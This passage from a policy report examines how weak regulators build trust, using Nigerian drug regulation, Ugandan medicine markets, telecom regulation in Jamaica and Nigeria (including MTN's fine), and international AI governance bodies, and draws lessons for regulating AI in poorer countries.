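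The courts gave Akunyili little help. Counterfeiters faced fines of only US$40 to US$80 or prison terms they might well avoid. By June 2006 the agency had won 45 convictions. It relied instead on measures that cost traders money without a trial. Officers raided shops and burned fake drugs in public, and Akunyili persuaded banks not to process import documents for some suppliers (WIPO's *Joining Forces to Combat Counterfeiting* (2006)).

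The agency's "Shine your Eyes" campaign also told buyers to ask for the NAFDAC registration number, and *Tackling the blind spot of poor-quality medicines in Universal Health Coverage* recalls that few people bought medicine without asking for it. The agency kept a share of the registration fees. If buyers insist on the number, companies have to register, and their fees support the agency. This resembles the version of Alalawi and colleagues' model in which a regulator loses its funding if users stop relying on it. However, the agency also took sponsorship from large drug companies, and senior officials at times diverted the fees, according to Klantschnig and Huang (2018), in *Fake Drugs*.

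In September 2005 Akunyili said that the share of fake medicines had fallen from nearly 70 per cent in 2002 to less than 10 per cent (Pambazuka News, *Huge gains in battle against fake drugs, government says*, 2005). The agency's survey a year later put it at 16.7 per cent, down from 41 per cent in 2001 (The Pharma Letter, *Nigeria's war on fake drugs shows progress*). A WHO study in 2005 found that 17 per cent of the medicines tested were counterfeit and another 36 per cent were substandard. In 2010 the agency reported that counterfeit and substandard medicines together made up less than 7 per cent.

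These figures measure different things. Klantschnig and Huang point out that Nigerian law counts an unregistered medicine as fake even if it is good, so the agency could reduce the number of fakes just by registering more products. The next table shows some of the laboratory studies that Gabel and colleagues compiled, along with their own. It separates pills without the stated ingredient from pills that have the wrong amount of it or do not dissolve properly.

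| Published | Medicines tested | Samples | No stated ingredient (%) | Substandard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Anti-infectives | 581 | 1.0 | 47 |
| 2009 | Antimalarials | 225 | 4.0 | 23 |
| 2011 | Antimalarials | 61 | 3.3 | 48 |
| 2016 | Artemisinin combinations | 3,024 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| 2019 | Antibiotics | 112 | 2.7 | 36 |
| 2019 (NAFDAC) | Antimalarials | 907 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 13 essential medicines | 260 | 1.5 | About 24 |

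Pills with no medicine in them were already rare in 2001, when official estimates put fakes at 41 to 68 per cent. The table therefore does not support the claim that fakes fell from 70 per cent to 10. It can't show that the campaign failed either, because the studies covered different drugs in different places, and the 2016 study allowed wider margins of error. Klantschnig and Huang think registration and public information reduced the number of bad medicines somewhat. They also found that wholesalers had set up their own task force to protect their markets' reputation, which they would hardly have done if buyers did not care.

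The exaggerated figures may also have affected trust. In a survey of 541 Nigerian health professionals, the average guess was that 49 per cent of medicines on the market were fake. A patient who believes that might well trust the agency and still hesitate to take a tablet that works. An AI regulator could cause the same problem by overstating the danger to make its achievements look larger.

The agency's record can still be read two ways. In September 2026 it announced 64 convictions (Obinna, *NAFDAC destroys N1.5trn fake Products, secures 64 convictions*, 2026), and in October it reported 213 raids and 474 new cases in eight months (Premium Times, *NAFDAC records 213 raids, 474 new cases in eight months*, 2026). *Fake Drugs, Drinks, Foods Everywhere* (Oboh, 2026) reports that traders still threaten the agency's officers and chase the vehicles that carry away seized goods. Ten days after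 the news of the raids, The Sun Nigeria ran its column on "regulatory failure". Confidence and criticism are both reasonable, since a seizure shows that the agency is working and also that there were illegal goods to find.

### Checking a pack by text message

Nigeria's scratch codes let buyers check a medicine without relying on the shop. The system, called the Mobile Authentication Service, covers important antibiotics and antimalarials and works as follows:

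1. The company that registered the medicine prints a unique code on each pack, under a panel that the buyer can scratch off.
2. The buyer texts the code, free of charge, to a number on the pack that belongs to one of five approved service providers.
3. The provider looks up the code and replies that the product is genuine, with its name, registration number, batch and expiry date.
4. The provider marks the code as used, so that anyone who sends it again gets a warning.

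The fourth step matters most, because otherwise a counterfeiter could buy one genuine pack and copy its code onto a thousand fakes.

The buyer no longer has to trust the shopkeeper, but she still has to trust the provider's database and the regulator that registered the product. The code shows where a pack came from but not what is in the pills. *Do anti-malarials in Africa meet quality standards?* warns that such codes may falsely reassure buyers, because registration does not guarantee quality.

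Gabel and colleagues tested 45 codes. They received 43 replies, in 38 seconds on average, and 42 identified the product as genuine. Three of those 42 products had moderate quality defects. None of the replies contained all the required information, and three described tablets as a brand of syrup. When the researchers sent 16 codes a second time, only eight produced the warning, while four produced the original assurance again and four produced no reply.

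A bigger weakness is that most packs have no code. Of 131 samples of medicines that should have had one, only 38 did, including two of the 64 made in Nigeria. None of the nine samples that the researchers classed as fake or probably fake had a code, but a missing code was still a weak warning, because 214 of the 260 samples in the study had none. A buyer who noticed that a code was missing could raise her estimate that the pack was fake only from 3.5 per cent (9 in 260) to 4.2 per cent (9 in 214). If every genuine pack had a code, a missing one would be close to proof that the pack was fake. How useful the check is to a buyer therefore depends on the regulator making every company comply, which is the kind of enforcement that the codes were supposed to make less necessary.

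### An honest seller in Ugandan villages

Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues tested a different remedy, competition from a seller of authentic medicine. They worked in 99 villages with Living Goods, an American non-profit organisation, and its partner BRAC. In each of 49 villages chosen at random, the organisations recruited a local woman to sell authentic malaria medicine door to door at 20 to 30 per cent below the usual price. The other 50 had no such seller.

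About a year later, shoppers with a prepared story about a sick uncle bought medicine from the existing drug shops. The researchers tested the pills with a hand-held laser scanner, which compares a pill's chemical fingerprint with that of an authentic one. In villages without the new seller, 37 per cent of the shops that had the medicine in stock sold fakes. The new seller's arrival cut the share of existing shops selling fakes by more than half and lowered those shops' prices by about 16 per cent. Some shops may have switched to authentic drugs and others may have stopped selling malaria medicine, but the sample was too small to tell how much each change contributed.

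The researchers explain the result with a model of what villagers can learn from their neighbours' recoveries. Some people with a fever have malaria, and others have something else that may pass without treatment.

| Medicine sold | If the other fevers pass by themselves | If the other fevers need a different drug |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Everyone recovers | Some recover |
| Fake | Some recover | Nobody recovers |

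In the model, when a village has only one shop, villagers who see some people recover can't tell whether the medicine is authentic or fake. If the two situations are equally likely, a dishonest shop gets away with selling fakes half the time. Once an honest seller arrives, both sellers' customers have the same mix of fevers, so any difference in recoveries exposes the fake. The dishonest shop then has to improve or lose its customers. A second dishonest seller would not have this effect, because both could sell fakes and villagers would have nothing better to compare them with.

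In villages with the new seller, households were about 20 per cent less likely to think that the nearest shop sold fakes. Their trust in the shops was therefore at least partly warranted, although it improved much less than the medicine did. The evidence on beliefs is also more limited than the evidence on pills, since the follow-up survey covered only 26 of the 57 villages that had drug shops. *Harnessing Market Forces to Fight Fake Drugs*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of early results, reports that drug quality improved less in villages where many people had false beliefs about what causes malaria, presumably because people who misunderstand the disease learn less from seeing who recovers.

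No inspectors were involved. The researchers think that stronger regulation might be the best solution in principle, but that countries with weak institutions can't introduce it quickly or cheaply. Their result suggests that a government could improve a market by making sure one reliable supplier operates in it.

### Contaminated syrups

Makers of liquid medicines use solvents such as glycerine and propylene glycol. Diethylene glycol, a cheaper industrial chemical that destroys the kidneys, sometimes ends up in the syrup instead. It caused the 1990 deaths in Nigeria, and in the same period contaminated paracetamol syrup killed many children in Bangladesh.

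In October 2022 WHO warned about four syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in Haryana, India, and linked them to the deaths of 66 children in The Gambia. The country had no laboratory that could test medicines. Indian officials tested samples and said they were not contaminated, but WHO stood by its results. Gambian parents could not have known which authority to believe. That December, Uzbekistan linked the deaths of 18 children to syrup from another Indian company, Marion Biotech. In 2024 an Uzbek court jailed more than 20 people over the deaths, which had by then reached 68.

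From June 2023 India required exporters to have cough syrup tested at a government laboratory or another approved one before shipping it. This was better than letting manufacturers vouch for their own syrup, and the case of Gujarat's pollution auditors shows why it matters who picks the tester. But the rule protected only foreign buyers, who could take their business elsewhere, and did not cover syrup sold in India, where parents had no such leverage. In autumn 2025 at least 20 young children died in the state of Madhya Pradesh after taking Coldrif, a syrup made in Tamil Nadu. Tests found that nearly half of one batch was diethylene glycol.

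A country that imports medicines can also have them tested before they are shipped. Nigeria has appointed laboratories in India and China to do this, according to *Global Pharmaceutical Regulation*. Smaller states may find it easier to share the work through the African Medicines Agency, a new continental body, but only 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its treaty by October 2026 (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026).

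A scandal can also drive people away from safe products. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared districts before and after the disclosure and found that vaccination fell more where Islamist parties had more support. As in the Bayesian example, people interpreted the same news according to what they already believed, and children missed vaccines that would have protected them.

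### What carries over to AI

Mystery shopping is probably the most useful idea for an AI regulator with little money. Officials could apply to a loan app as two invented customers who differ only in their home district, and compare the answers. They would not need access to the model or the company's permission, but they would need legal cover for the false identities and many more than two applications. Outsiders could do some of this work too. In September 2022 Gabel and colleagues found that 21 of 22 samples of dexamethasone, a steroid, were below standard, and told WHO. NAFDAC issued a recall 22 days later, so a regulator can act quickly on evidence it did not have the staff to collect.

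However, the Ugandan scanner worked because the researchers had an authentic pill to compare with, and there is no authentic version of a credit score. Testing an app with two invented applicants can show that it treats districts differently, but officials would still have to decide whether that was unfair or reflected a real difference in repayment.

A drug also stays the same after approval unless the manufacturer changes it or somebody stores it badly, but a company can replace the model behind an AI service overnight and keep the same name and registration number. The approval would then describe the old model. Regulators could require companies to report major updates and log versions, much as drug makers use batch numbers, but would have to repeat their tests far more often than they do for drugs.

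Codes like Nigeria's could show whether an app is the one the regulator registered. That would help against impostors, such as the fraudsters who cloned Martins Vincent Otse's voice, if every legitimate service had a code. A code would not show whether a registered lender's decisions were fair, though people might easily assume it did.

The Ugandan approach would suit services whose results people can compare. If a government or a charity offered reliable farming advice through a chatbot, farmers could see whose crops did better, and rival services would have a reason to improve. But people who are refused a loan would have nothing to compare the decision with.

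Harm from AI is also harder to trace than harm from medicines. Kidney failure in small children is rare enough that Gambian doctors noticed the cases, and investigators could then ask what the children had taken. When a scoring model wrongly turns down a few thousand people, each of them sees only their own refusal, and no one in a position like the doctors' sees the refusals together.

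## The record of telecom regulators

A phone company can't operate unnoticed, because it puts up masts, sends bills and needs a licence. Telecom regulators therefore know whom they regulate, while Uganda's drug regulator faces shops with no licence. Researchers have studied telecom rules in poorer countries for more than thirty years, but mostly to find out what makes companies trust the state.

### Rules that investors believe

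*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecom regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to see why privatised phone companies did better in some political settings than in others.

*The Institutions of Regulation* (Spiller and Tommasi, 2004) explains the problem behind the comparison. A telephone network costs a great deal to build, is worth little elsewhere, and serves so many voters that politicians care about its prices. Suppose a network costs $100 million, its equipment would fetch $10 million elsewhere, it costs $5 million a year to run, and investors want a 10 per cent return. Before building, they need to expect revenue of $15 million a year. Once the network is built, they will keep it running for anything above $6 million, which covers the running costs and a return on the resale value. A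 government can therefore force prices down until revenue is just over $6 million without interrupting service before the next election, and investors who foresee this don't build.

Levy and Spiller describe three conditions that make a government's promises to investors credible:

1. The rules limit the regulator's discretion, for example over prices.
2. Something limits the government's power to change the regulatory system itself.
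3. Courts or similar institutions enforce both limits.

Levy and Spiller (1994) find that many kinds of regulatory procedure can work as long as something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies do not make long-term investments, and state ownership may be the only workable arrangement.

Their advice to weak states is to write simple, rigid rules. Levy (1997), in *How Can States Foster Markets?*, illustrates this with Britain, where the regulator capped utility prices using the formula

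permitted price rise = inflation − X

and chose X itself. With inflation at 5 per cent and X at 2, prices could rise by 3 per cent. A regulator that set X at 20 could ruin the company, but Britain's courts and Parliament made that unlikely. Where such checks are weaker, Levy suggests fixing X in advance and sharing unexpectedly high profits by a formula that is also agreed beforehand. The Philippines went further and signed rigid contracts with private electricity generators that the companies could enforce abroad.

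All of this concerns credibility to investors, who fear that the state will do too much, while citizens worried about AI mostly fear that it will do too little. A government could meet all three conditions without fining anyone. The conditions still matter to citizens because limits on discretion make extortion harder, but they give officials no reason to act on a complaint.

### Jamaica's licence

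The World Bank held up Jamaica as a model. Under colonial rule and just after independence, a precise licence bound both the state and the phone company, and the network grew steadily. In 1966 the country replaced the licence with a commission modelled on American ones. Jamaica had almost no checks on its commission, whereas the United States has constitutional protection for property and well-developed rules for how agencies decide. According to Levy, price controls became harsher until the government took the company over. After a decade of underinvestment, Jamaica privatised it again in 1987 under a licence like the old one, and investment surged.

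Spiller explains in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* that a contract could do this because some courts that usually defer to the government still uphold contracts, and because the state can't rewrite a licence on its own. Spiller also warned that Jamaica's arrangement might not last, since a high guaranteed return and a long monopoly would tempt a later government to renegotiate.

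*Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge, 2002) reports that Jamaica's 1988 telephone licences ran for 25 years and guaranteed the company, which the British firm Cable & Wireless soon controlled, an after-tax return of 17.5 to 20 per cent on equity. The company's claim to a monopoly over all services was weak, because it rested partly on an 1893 act that described telephones in terms of wires. Cable & Wireless went to court to keep new competitors out and failed, and the government's own lawyer argued that the licences were unconstitutional. Meanwhile, an American ruling was cutting what US carriers paid to connect a call to Jamaica from 57.5 cents a minute to 19, which removed much of the company's profit. In 1999 the company agreed to give up its monopoly in stages.

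Stirton and Lodge conclude that Jamaica's telecom licence never secured the commitment that Levy and Spiller saw in it. Investors still put in money for about a decade, so their belief in the licence seems to have mattered more than its legal strength. Investors, like citizens, can evidently trust a rule for years even when the law behind it is weak. Jamaican callers gained a larger network but had to accept a monopoly in return, and the licence gave them no new way to complain about it.

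### What independent regulators changed

If telecom regulation reached ordinary people, it should show up in how many of them could get a phone. Wallsten (1999), in *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*, tested this with data on 30 countries in Africa and Latin America from 1984 to 1997. The method compares each country with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between countries, and controls for income, population and other factors. Wallsten let the effect of privatisation depend on whether the country had a telecom regulator outside the direct control of a ministry:

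effect of privatisation = b + c × R

Here R is 1 if there was a separate regulator and 0 if not. For main telephone lines per hundred people, b was −1.45 and c was 1.24. The table gives the results for three measures of service.

| Measure | Average in the data | Privatisation without a separate regulator | Privatisation with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lines per 100 people | 4.45 | −1.45 | −0.21 |
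| Connection capacity per 100 people | 5.30 | −1.48 | +0.09 |
| Payphones per million people | 816 | −220 | +648 |

Privatizing the phone company without a separate regulator was associated with worse service on all three measures. Payphones are the most relevant measure here, since people too poor to own a phone could use them. But a separate regulator had no clear benefit where the state still owned the company. Competition helped more consistently, and each rival mobile operator was associated with about 0.25 more main lines per hundred people. Similarly, in Ugandan villages, existing shops sold better medicine after an honest competitor arrived, without any inspectors.

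These are correlations, and Wallsten doubts that they isolate a regulator's effect. A yes-or-no variable for having a separate regulator doesn't measure its budget, staff or powers. Governments that created one were probably inclined to reform, and might have improved phone service in other ways. Bad service may also have prompted governments to privatise, which would make privatisation look harmful.

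Later studies tried to measure independence better. *The degree of commitment to regulator independence* covers 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1990 and 2004 and combines independence on paper with independence in practice. Having a regulator that was independent in both senses was associated with better telecom performance, and purely legal measures seemed to understate the benefit. Montoya and Trillas (2009), who studied 23 countries in the same region, also warn that legal indices can misrepresent how far a state can commit itself. *Independent regulators* finds that independence had a significant but modest effect on how many people had phones, after accounting for independence in practice and for the possibility that better service encourages reform. By the paper's own account, the statistical tools for that second correction were far from perfect.

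*Effective Regulation in Latin American Countries*, by contrast, found that having an autonomous agency did not appear to matter, while clearly defined roles, transparency and public participation did. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda point out that independence is largely subjective, and cite Wallsten's later warning that regulators have reason to call themselves independent when they aren't. If the law is a poor guide to how a regulator behaves, a study that uses the law to measure independence will underestimate the effect of real independence, even if that effect is large.

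Jamaica shows how much a regulator's existence on paper can differ from its actual power. Its Office of Utilities Regulation, designed on British lines, began work in 1997. The act that created it gave it authority over "approved organisations", but nobody had approved any, so it could only advise the minister. A levy on the same organisations was supposed to fund it, but Cable & Wireless declined to pay. Parliament fixed the problem in 2000. A yes-or-no measure of whether a country has a separate regulator would probably have counted Jamaica as having one throughout.

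Britain's aid agency spent half a million pounds over two years training the office's staff and lending it an economist from the British telecom regulator. Stirton and Lodge think this helped, but one of the agency's representatives told them it would have helped more if the law giving the office its powers had come first. That supports passing an AI law early, provided the law gives the regulator powers over named companies and a budget those companies can't withhold.

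### Designing rules for a weak regulator

Estache and Wren-Lewis (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries*, argue that many infrastructure reforms disappointed because policymakers relied on theory that did not suit the institutions of poorer countries. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2012) list four weaknesses that regulatory design has to allow for: limited regulatory capacity, limited accountability, limited commitment and limited fiscal efficiency (roughly, the state has trouble raising and spending money well).

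The first three weaknesses can call for different rules. Limited commitment favours a promise like Jamaica's guaranteed return, because investors know what they will get. But under that promise Cable & Wireless could raise its profits by investing more, even in services that lost money, so somebody had to check its spending. A regulator with limited capacity can't do that well and would find a fixed price ceiling easier to apply. Limited accountability lets officials sell favours or serve a minister, which is a reason to leave them few decisions. But rigid rules also waste what good inspectors know, as the Gujarat experiments showed.

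A weak AI regulator faces the same trade-off between rules that are easy to enforce and rules that last. Rules that officials can apply with little judgment, such as a duty to register a system or label its output, leave little room for bribes and need few specialists, but they go out of date. An AI law that defined its subject as narrowly as Jamaica's 1893 act defined telephones would soon fail to cover most of the AI systems people use.

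Chile built credibility for its new electricity rules by applying them while the state still owned the companies, so investors could see how the system worked before they bought. A government could likewise apply its AI rules to its own ministries first and publish what it finds. Citizens would then see whether the regulator was willing to embarrass an official, though a government that expected to fail this test would avoid it.

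### Nigeria's fine on MTN

In 2015 the Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecom regulator, ordered mobile operators to cut off unregistered SIM cards. MTN, a South African company, still had 5.1 million of them working after the August deadline. Nigeria was its largest market, with about 60 million subscribers (DW's *Nigerian executive steps down over fine* (2015)), so about one in twelve of its lines there should have been cut off.

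In October the commission fined MTN 1.04 trillion naira (about US$5.2 billion), or about 200,000 naira (US$1,000) per SIM card. MTN's chief executive resigned in November. The amount of the fine then changed three times.

| Stage | Fine (billion naira) | Approximate US dollars | Naira per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 1,040 | 5.2 billion | 204,000 |
| Reduced, December 2015 | 674 | 3.4 billion | 132,000 |
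| Raised again | 780 | 3.9 billion | 153,000 |
| Settled, June 2016 | 330 | 1.7 billion | 65,000 |

Even after the first cut, the penalty was the largest that any regulator had imposed on a telecom operator (TechCentral, *MTN Nigeria fine reduced by a third*, 2015). The commission gave MTN until 31 December to pay, but the dispute went to the Federal High Court in Lagos (Technology Times, *MTN Nigeria to pay N330 billion deal in final fine settlement deal*, 2016) while the two sides kept negotiating. MTN made a "good faith payment" of 50 billion naira in February 2016 (Tredger, *MTN Nigeria settles fine*, 2016). Under the June settlement, it would pay the remaining 280 billion over three years and list its Nigerian company on the local stock exchange.

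The commission's head, Umar Danbatta, told Techpoint Africa that the commission took care not to "cripple the business interest" of operators, especially in a weak world economy. According to Engineering News' *MTN close to paying off 330bn naira fine in Nigeria*, MTN had paid 275 billion naira by May 2019, and it paid the last 55 billion that month. An MTN executive said the company had met every deadline (ITPulse (2019)).

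Paying in instalments reduced the fine's dollar value because the naira lost much of its value after the settlement. The last payment was worth about US$280 million at the June 2016 exchange rate but about US$180 million at the May 2019 rate. According to TechCentral's figures, the whole settlement was worth little more than half its official dollar value at the unofficial exchange rate on the day of the deal.

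MTN paid less than a third of the fine the commission first announced, so other operators will presumably expect a discount too. The reduced fine could still deter them. If an unregistered line earned an operator 1,000 naira a month, it would have to stay connected for more than five years to earn back the 65,000 naira fine for that line. Under the compliance condition, a large enough fine can still deter after a deep discount, particularly when violations are easy to detect.

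This case also has the most complete enforcement record in this report, because anyone can trace the fine from the violation to the last payment. By contrast, Nigeria's data protection commission kept the terms of its settlement with Meta private.

### Why the commission could collect

Several conditions made the fine collectable, and few of them depended on the commission's skill. Unregistered cards are easy to count from an operator's own records, so the dispute was about money rather than whether MTN had broken the rule. An operator also needs a licence and the right to use radio frequencies to run a mobile network legally, and the state grants both. These reports give no sign that the commission threatened to withdraw MTN's licence, but both sides would have known that refusing to pay might lead to losing it.

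MTN could not easily leave either. Its masts and cables had little value outside Nigeria, and leaving would have meant giving up its largest market. Levy and Spiller worried about the same kind of sunk costs. Such costs allow a state to collect a deserved fine, but also to squeeze a company that has done nothing wrong. So a fine that falls, rises and falls again within eight months would worry investors even if they agreed that MTN was guilty. DW reported that the government had both security and financial motives.

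The stock exchange listing may make a similar fine less likely. Spiller expects that wider local ownership makes it politically harder for a government to expropriate a company, because voters share the loss. Since 2019 Nigerians have been able to buy shares in MTN Nigeria on the Lagos exchange, and the company's *₦200,000,000,000 Bond Issuance Programme* (2021) offered debt to investors there. Local ownership protects the company from expropriation, but it may also protect it from fines it deserves.

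### What SIM registration did for the public

There appears to be no good study of whether the registration rule reduced fraud in Nigeria or made people more confident in their phones. The fine isn't evidence of either, since it punished MTN for leaving unregistered cards connected, not for how people used them. Registration might help the police trace a caller who demands money, but only if the register has the caller's real name. A fraudster can buy a card that somebody else registered, and a regulator that only counts unregistered cards will not notice.

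The people most likely to notice this kind of enforcement are those whose phones stop working because they never registered them, while people spared a scam call never learn of it. News of the fine reached many more people, who could have seen it, like the penalties against Meta, as either a show of strength or a grab for money. A survey could distinguish these reactions by asking people what they thought the fine was for and whether they would now report a fraudulent call.

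### AI providers without a licence

Regulators have much less leverage over many AI companies than over telecom operators. A company in California can offer a chatbot to people in Accra without a Ghanaian licence, office or mast. If Ghana fined it, the company could refuse to pay and would lose at most its Ghanaian customers, and only if the government managed to block the service. The penalty F in the compliance condition is then no larger than the value of that market. Meta has advertisers and a local company in Nigeria, yet it could still threaten to shut down its services there. MTN could hardly have made that threat because it had already built masts in the country.

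Governments could create leverage by requiring a licence. Kenya's data protection commissioner was able to cancel Worldcoin's registration certificates because Worldcoin needed them, and Nigeria's delisting of loan apps works similarly. A licensing rule for AI would need a way to cut off companies that ignore it, such as orders to mobile operators, but this would also cut off people who find the service useful. Licensing might also attract bribes.

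A cheaper approach is to use existing licences. A bank needs a licence wherever its credit-scoring model comes from, and so does a mobile operator that puts an AI assistant on its customer line. The regulator could hold the bank responsible for refusing credit unfairly and leave it to demand information from the developer. Like MTN, the bank has a building, local staff and a reason to stay. This approach would not cover free chatbots that people use directly, and a small bank may not get much information from a large foreign supplier.

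Some AI companies may also build data centres in poorer countries, which would give those governments assets they could threaten. The companies would then want guarantees like those Cable & Wireless obtained in Jamaica, and a government eager for the investment might promise not to regulate them strictly.

Market size also matters. MTN stayed in Nigeria and paid its fine because it had 60 million subscribers there. If a country with a few million internet users demanded a licence, a local office and a deposit against future fines, a company might stop offering its service there.

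## International AI safety regimes that depend on national enforcement

A country too small to make foreign AI companies obey its rules could join other countries in a common set of rules. But international agreements seldom come with inspectors who can fine a company or close a data centre, so the signatories' own officials and courts do the enforcing. Trusting an AI treaty therefore means trusting a national regulator, either one's own or another country's.

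### What a regime would ask of each state

Very few states have a developer of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) to supervise. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Supervising such a developer means testing its models before release, checking its safeguards and being able to stop a release. The panel reports that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

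More states would have to supervise large computing sites and the trade in AI chips. This is more like customs work than software testing, because officials have to know which chips entered the country, who bought them and whether they are still on site. In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. A state with no large data centre can still matter if chips pass through its ports. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip supply chains, plans a platform to trace and speed up shipments and will try it first with Panama's ports and customs.

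Every state has to police how people use AI, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see this or take the model back. Safeguards also work less well in languages with little machine-readable text. The United Nations panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money platforms and local languages, which a safety team in California might not think to test for.

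### Goals that fail at the weakest member

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a round island whose residents each build a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so it doesn't help if one resident builds higher than the others. Other goals depend on the best effort. If several countries try to develop a vaccine and one succeeds, everybody can use it. With g₁ to gₙ as the efforts of n states, the two cases are

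weakest link: protection = the lowest of g₁, g₂, …, gₙ

best shot: protection = the highest of g₁, g₂, …, gₙ

Weakest-link goals, where one state's failure is enough to cause harm everywhere, become harder to meet as more states have to succeed. Suppose each state has a 0.99 chance of stopping a dangerous activity on its territory. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99³, or 0.97, for three states, but 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 0.15, for 190 states. Even three regulators with a 0.9 chance each would do far better than those 190, since 0.9³ is 0.73. The calculation exaggerates the danger somewhat, because it assumes that an offender can find and use any gap.

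| Task | States that must act | What protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising frontier developers | Two or three, perhaps a few more | The weakest of those few |
| Supervising computing sites and chips | Dozens | The weakest state that chips can reach, unless chip makers' home states control sales |
| Stopping misuse that harms people abroad | All | The weakest state |
| Stopping misuse that harms people at home | All, each for itself | Mostly each state's own regulator |
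| Finding flaws and sharing fixes | Any | The best effort |

Poorer states' weak enforcement therefore does little harm to the supervision of frontier developers, as long as no developer moves there. These states depend entirely on how well Washington and Beijing supervise those developers. Chips are a mixed case. A few governments could control the supply at its source, because ASML makes most of the world's machines for printing the most advanced chips, TSMC makes most of those chips and Nvidia designs most of them. But once the chips are sold, a buyer can move them to wherever officials check least carefully.

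The states on which enforcement depends may change. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that an agreement must control every place with enough capacity to violate it. This requires preventing secret acquisition of that capacity, finding any that already lies outside the system, and preventing escape from the system. Existing proposals concentrate on preventing escape. But the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, so more actors could break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". In a hypothetical case, if a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut the number by two-thirds each year, it would need about 1,200 after four years. A medium-sized company in almost any country could hide that many, so enforcement would depend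 on all states instead of a few strong ones.

Misuse within one country fits neither of Hirshleifer's cases well. The Nigerians who lost money to a cloned voice needed Nigerian police and a Nigerian regulator, and perfect supervision of laboratories in California would have helped them only if it had kept the cloning tool off the market. An international regime may therefore do little for public trust in poorer countries. People there are unlikely to notice whether it controls the most dangerous models, since success means that nothing happens, but they will notice fraud and unfair loan refusals, which it mostly leaves to the national regulator.

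### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened for signature the only binding international treaty devoted to AI in general. The convention covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

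The convention leaves enforcement entirely to national bodies. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, which must work independently and have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". On paper, this is a better standard than most national AI strategies set. People must also be able to complain to the authorities when AI violates their human rights. But nobody checks whether a party's oversight body has staff. Each party reports on its own activities within two years and periodically after that, and a conference of the parties discusses how the convention is applied and can make recommendations. The convention does not provide for ratings or penalties, and states settle disputes by negotiation.

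The Council of Europe's AI convention offers little to weaker states. The parties must cooperate with one another, but they are only "encouraged, as appropriate" to help countries outside the convention comply with it and join. The convention provides no fund for oversight bodies, and parties that don't belong to the Council of Europe must contribute to the conference's costs. A country that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

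The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, but this does not count toward the three because the EU is not a member state. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Since the convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, it cannot do so before 2027. The signatories include middle-income countries such as Albania, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, but no African countries.

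States that sign the convention on AI and human rights also choose how far its rules apply to private companies. The EU will apply them through its AI Act and Norway will apply the convention's own principles, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Ukrainians therefore cannot tell from their country's signature what would happen to a bank that broke the rules.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the institutes

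The UN's two new AI bodies do not enforce anything. The General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. Participation has grown since an earlier count, cited by the panel, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

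Of the groups that made more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first, as Tanner and colleagues report. For a state with a dozen officials the two are hard to separate, because a safety rule has no effect until someone can apply it. The co-chairs' summary lists institutional capacity among the factors that determine which countries can govern AI and calls for sustained investment, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but it doesn't commit any government to pay. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

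The panel counts more than 40 kinds of AI governance instrument and says the evidence that they work is thin, which gives governments reason to be modest about what they have built so far. Some instruments have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. The panel warns that governance may become symbolic without effective measurement.

A third body, the network of AI safety institutes, works on the science of testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government reports that the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK AISI (2026) says the network has since produced a document on good practice in evaluation. This work could help a regulator test a model, which would raise p in the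 compliance condition, but it gives no one power over the company.

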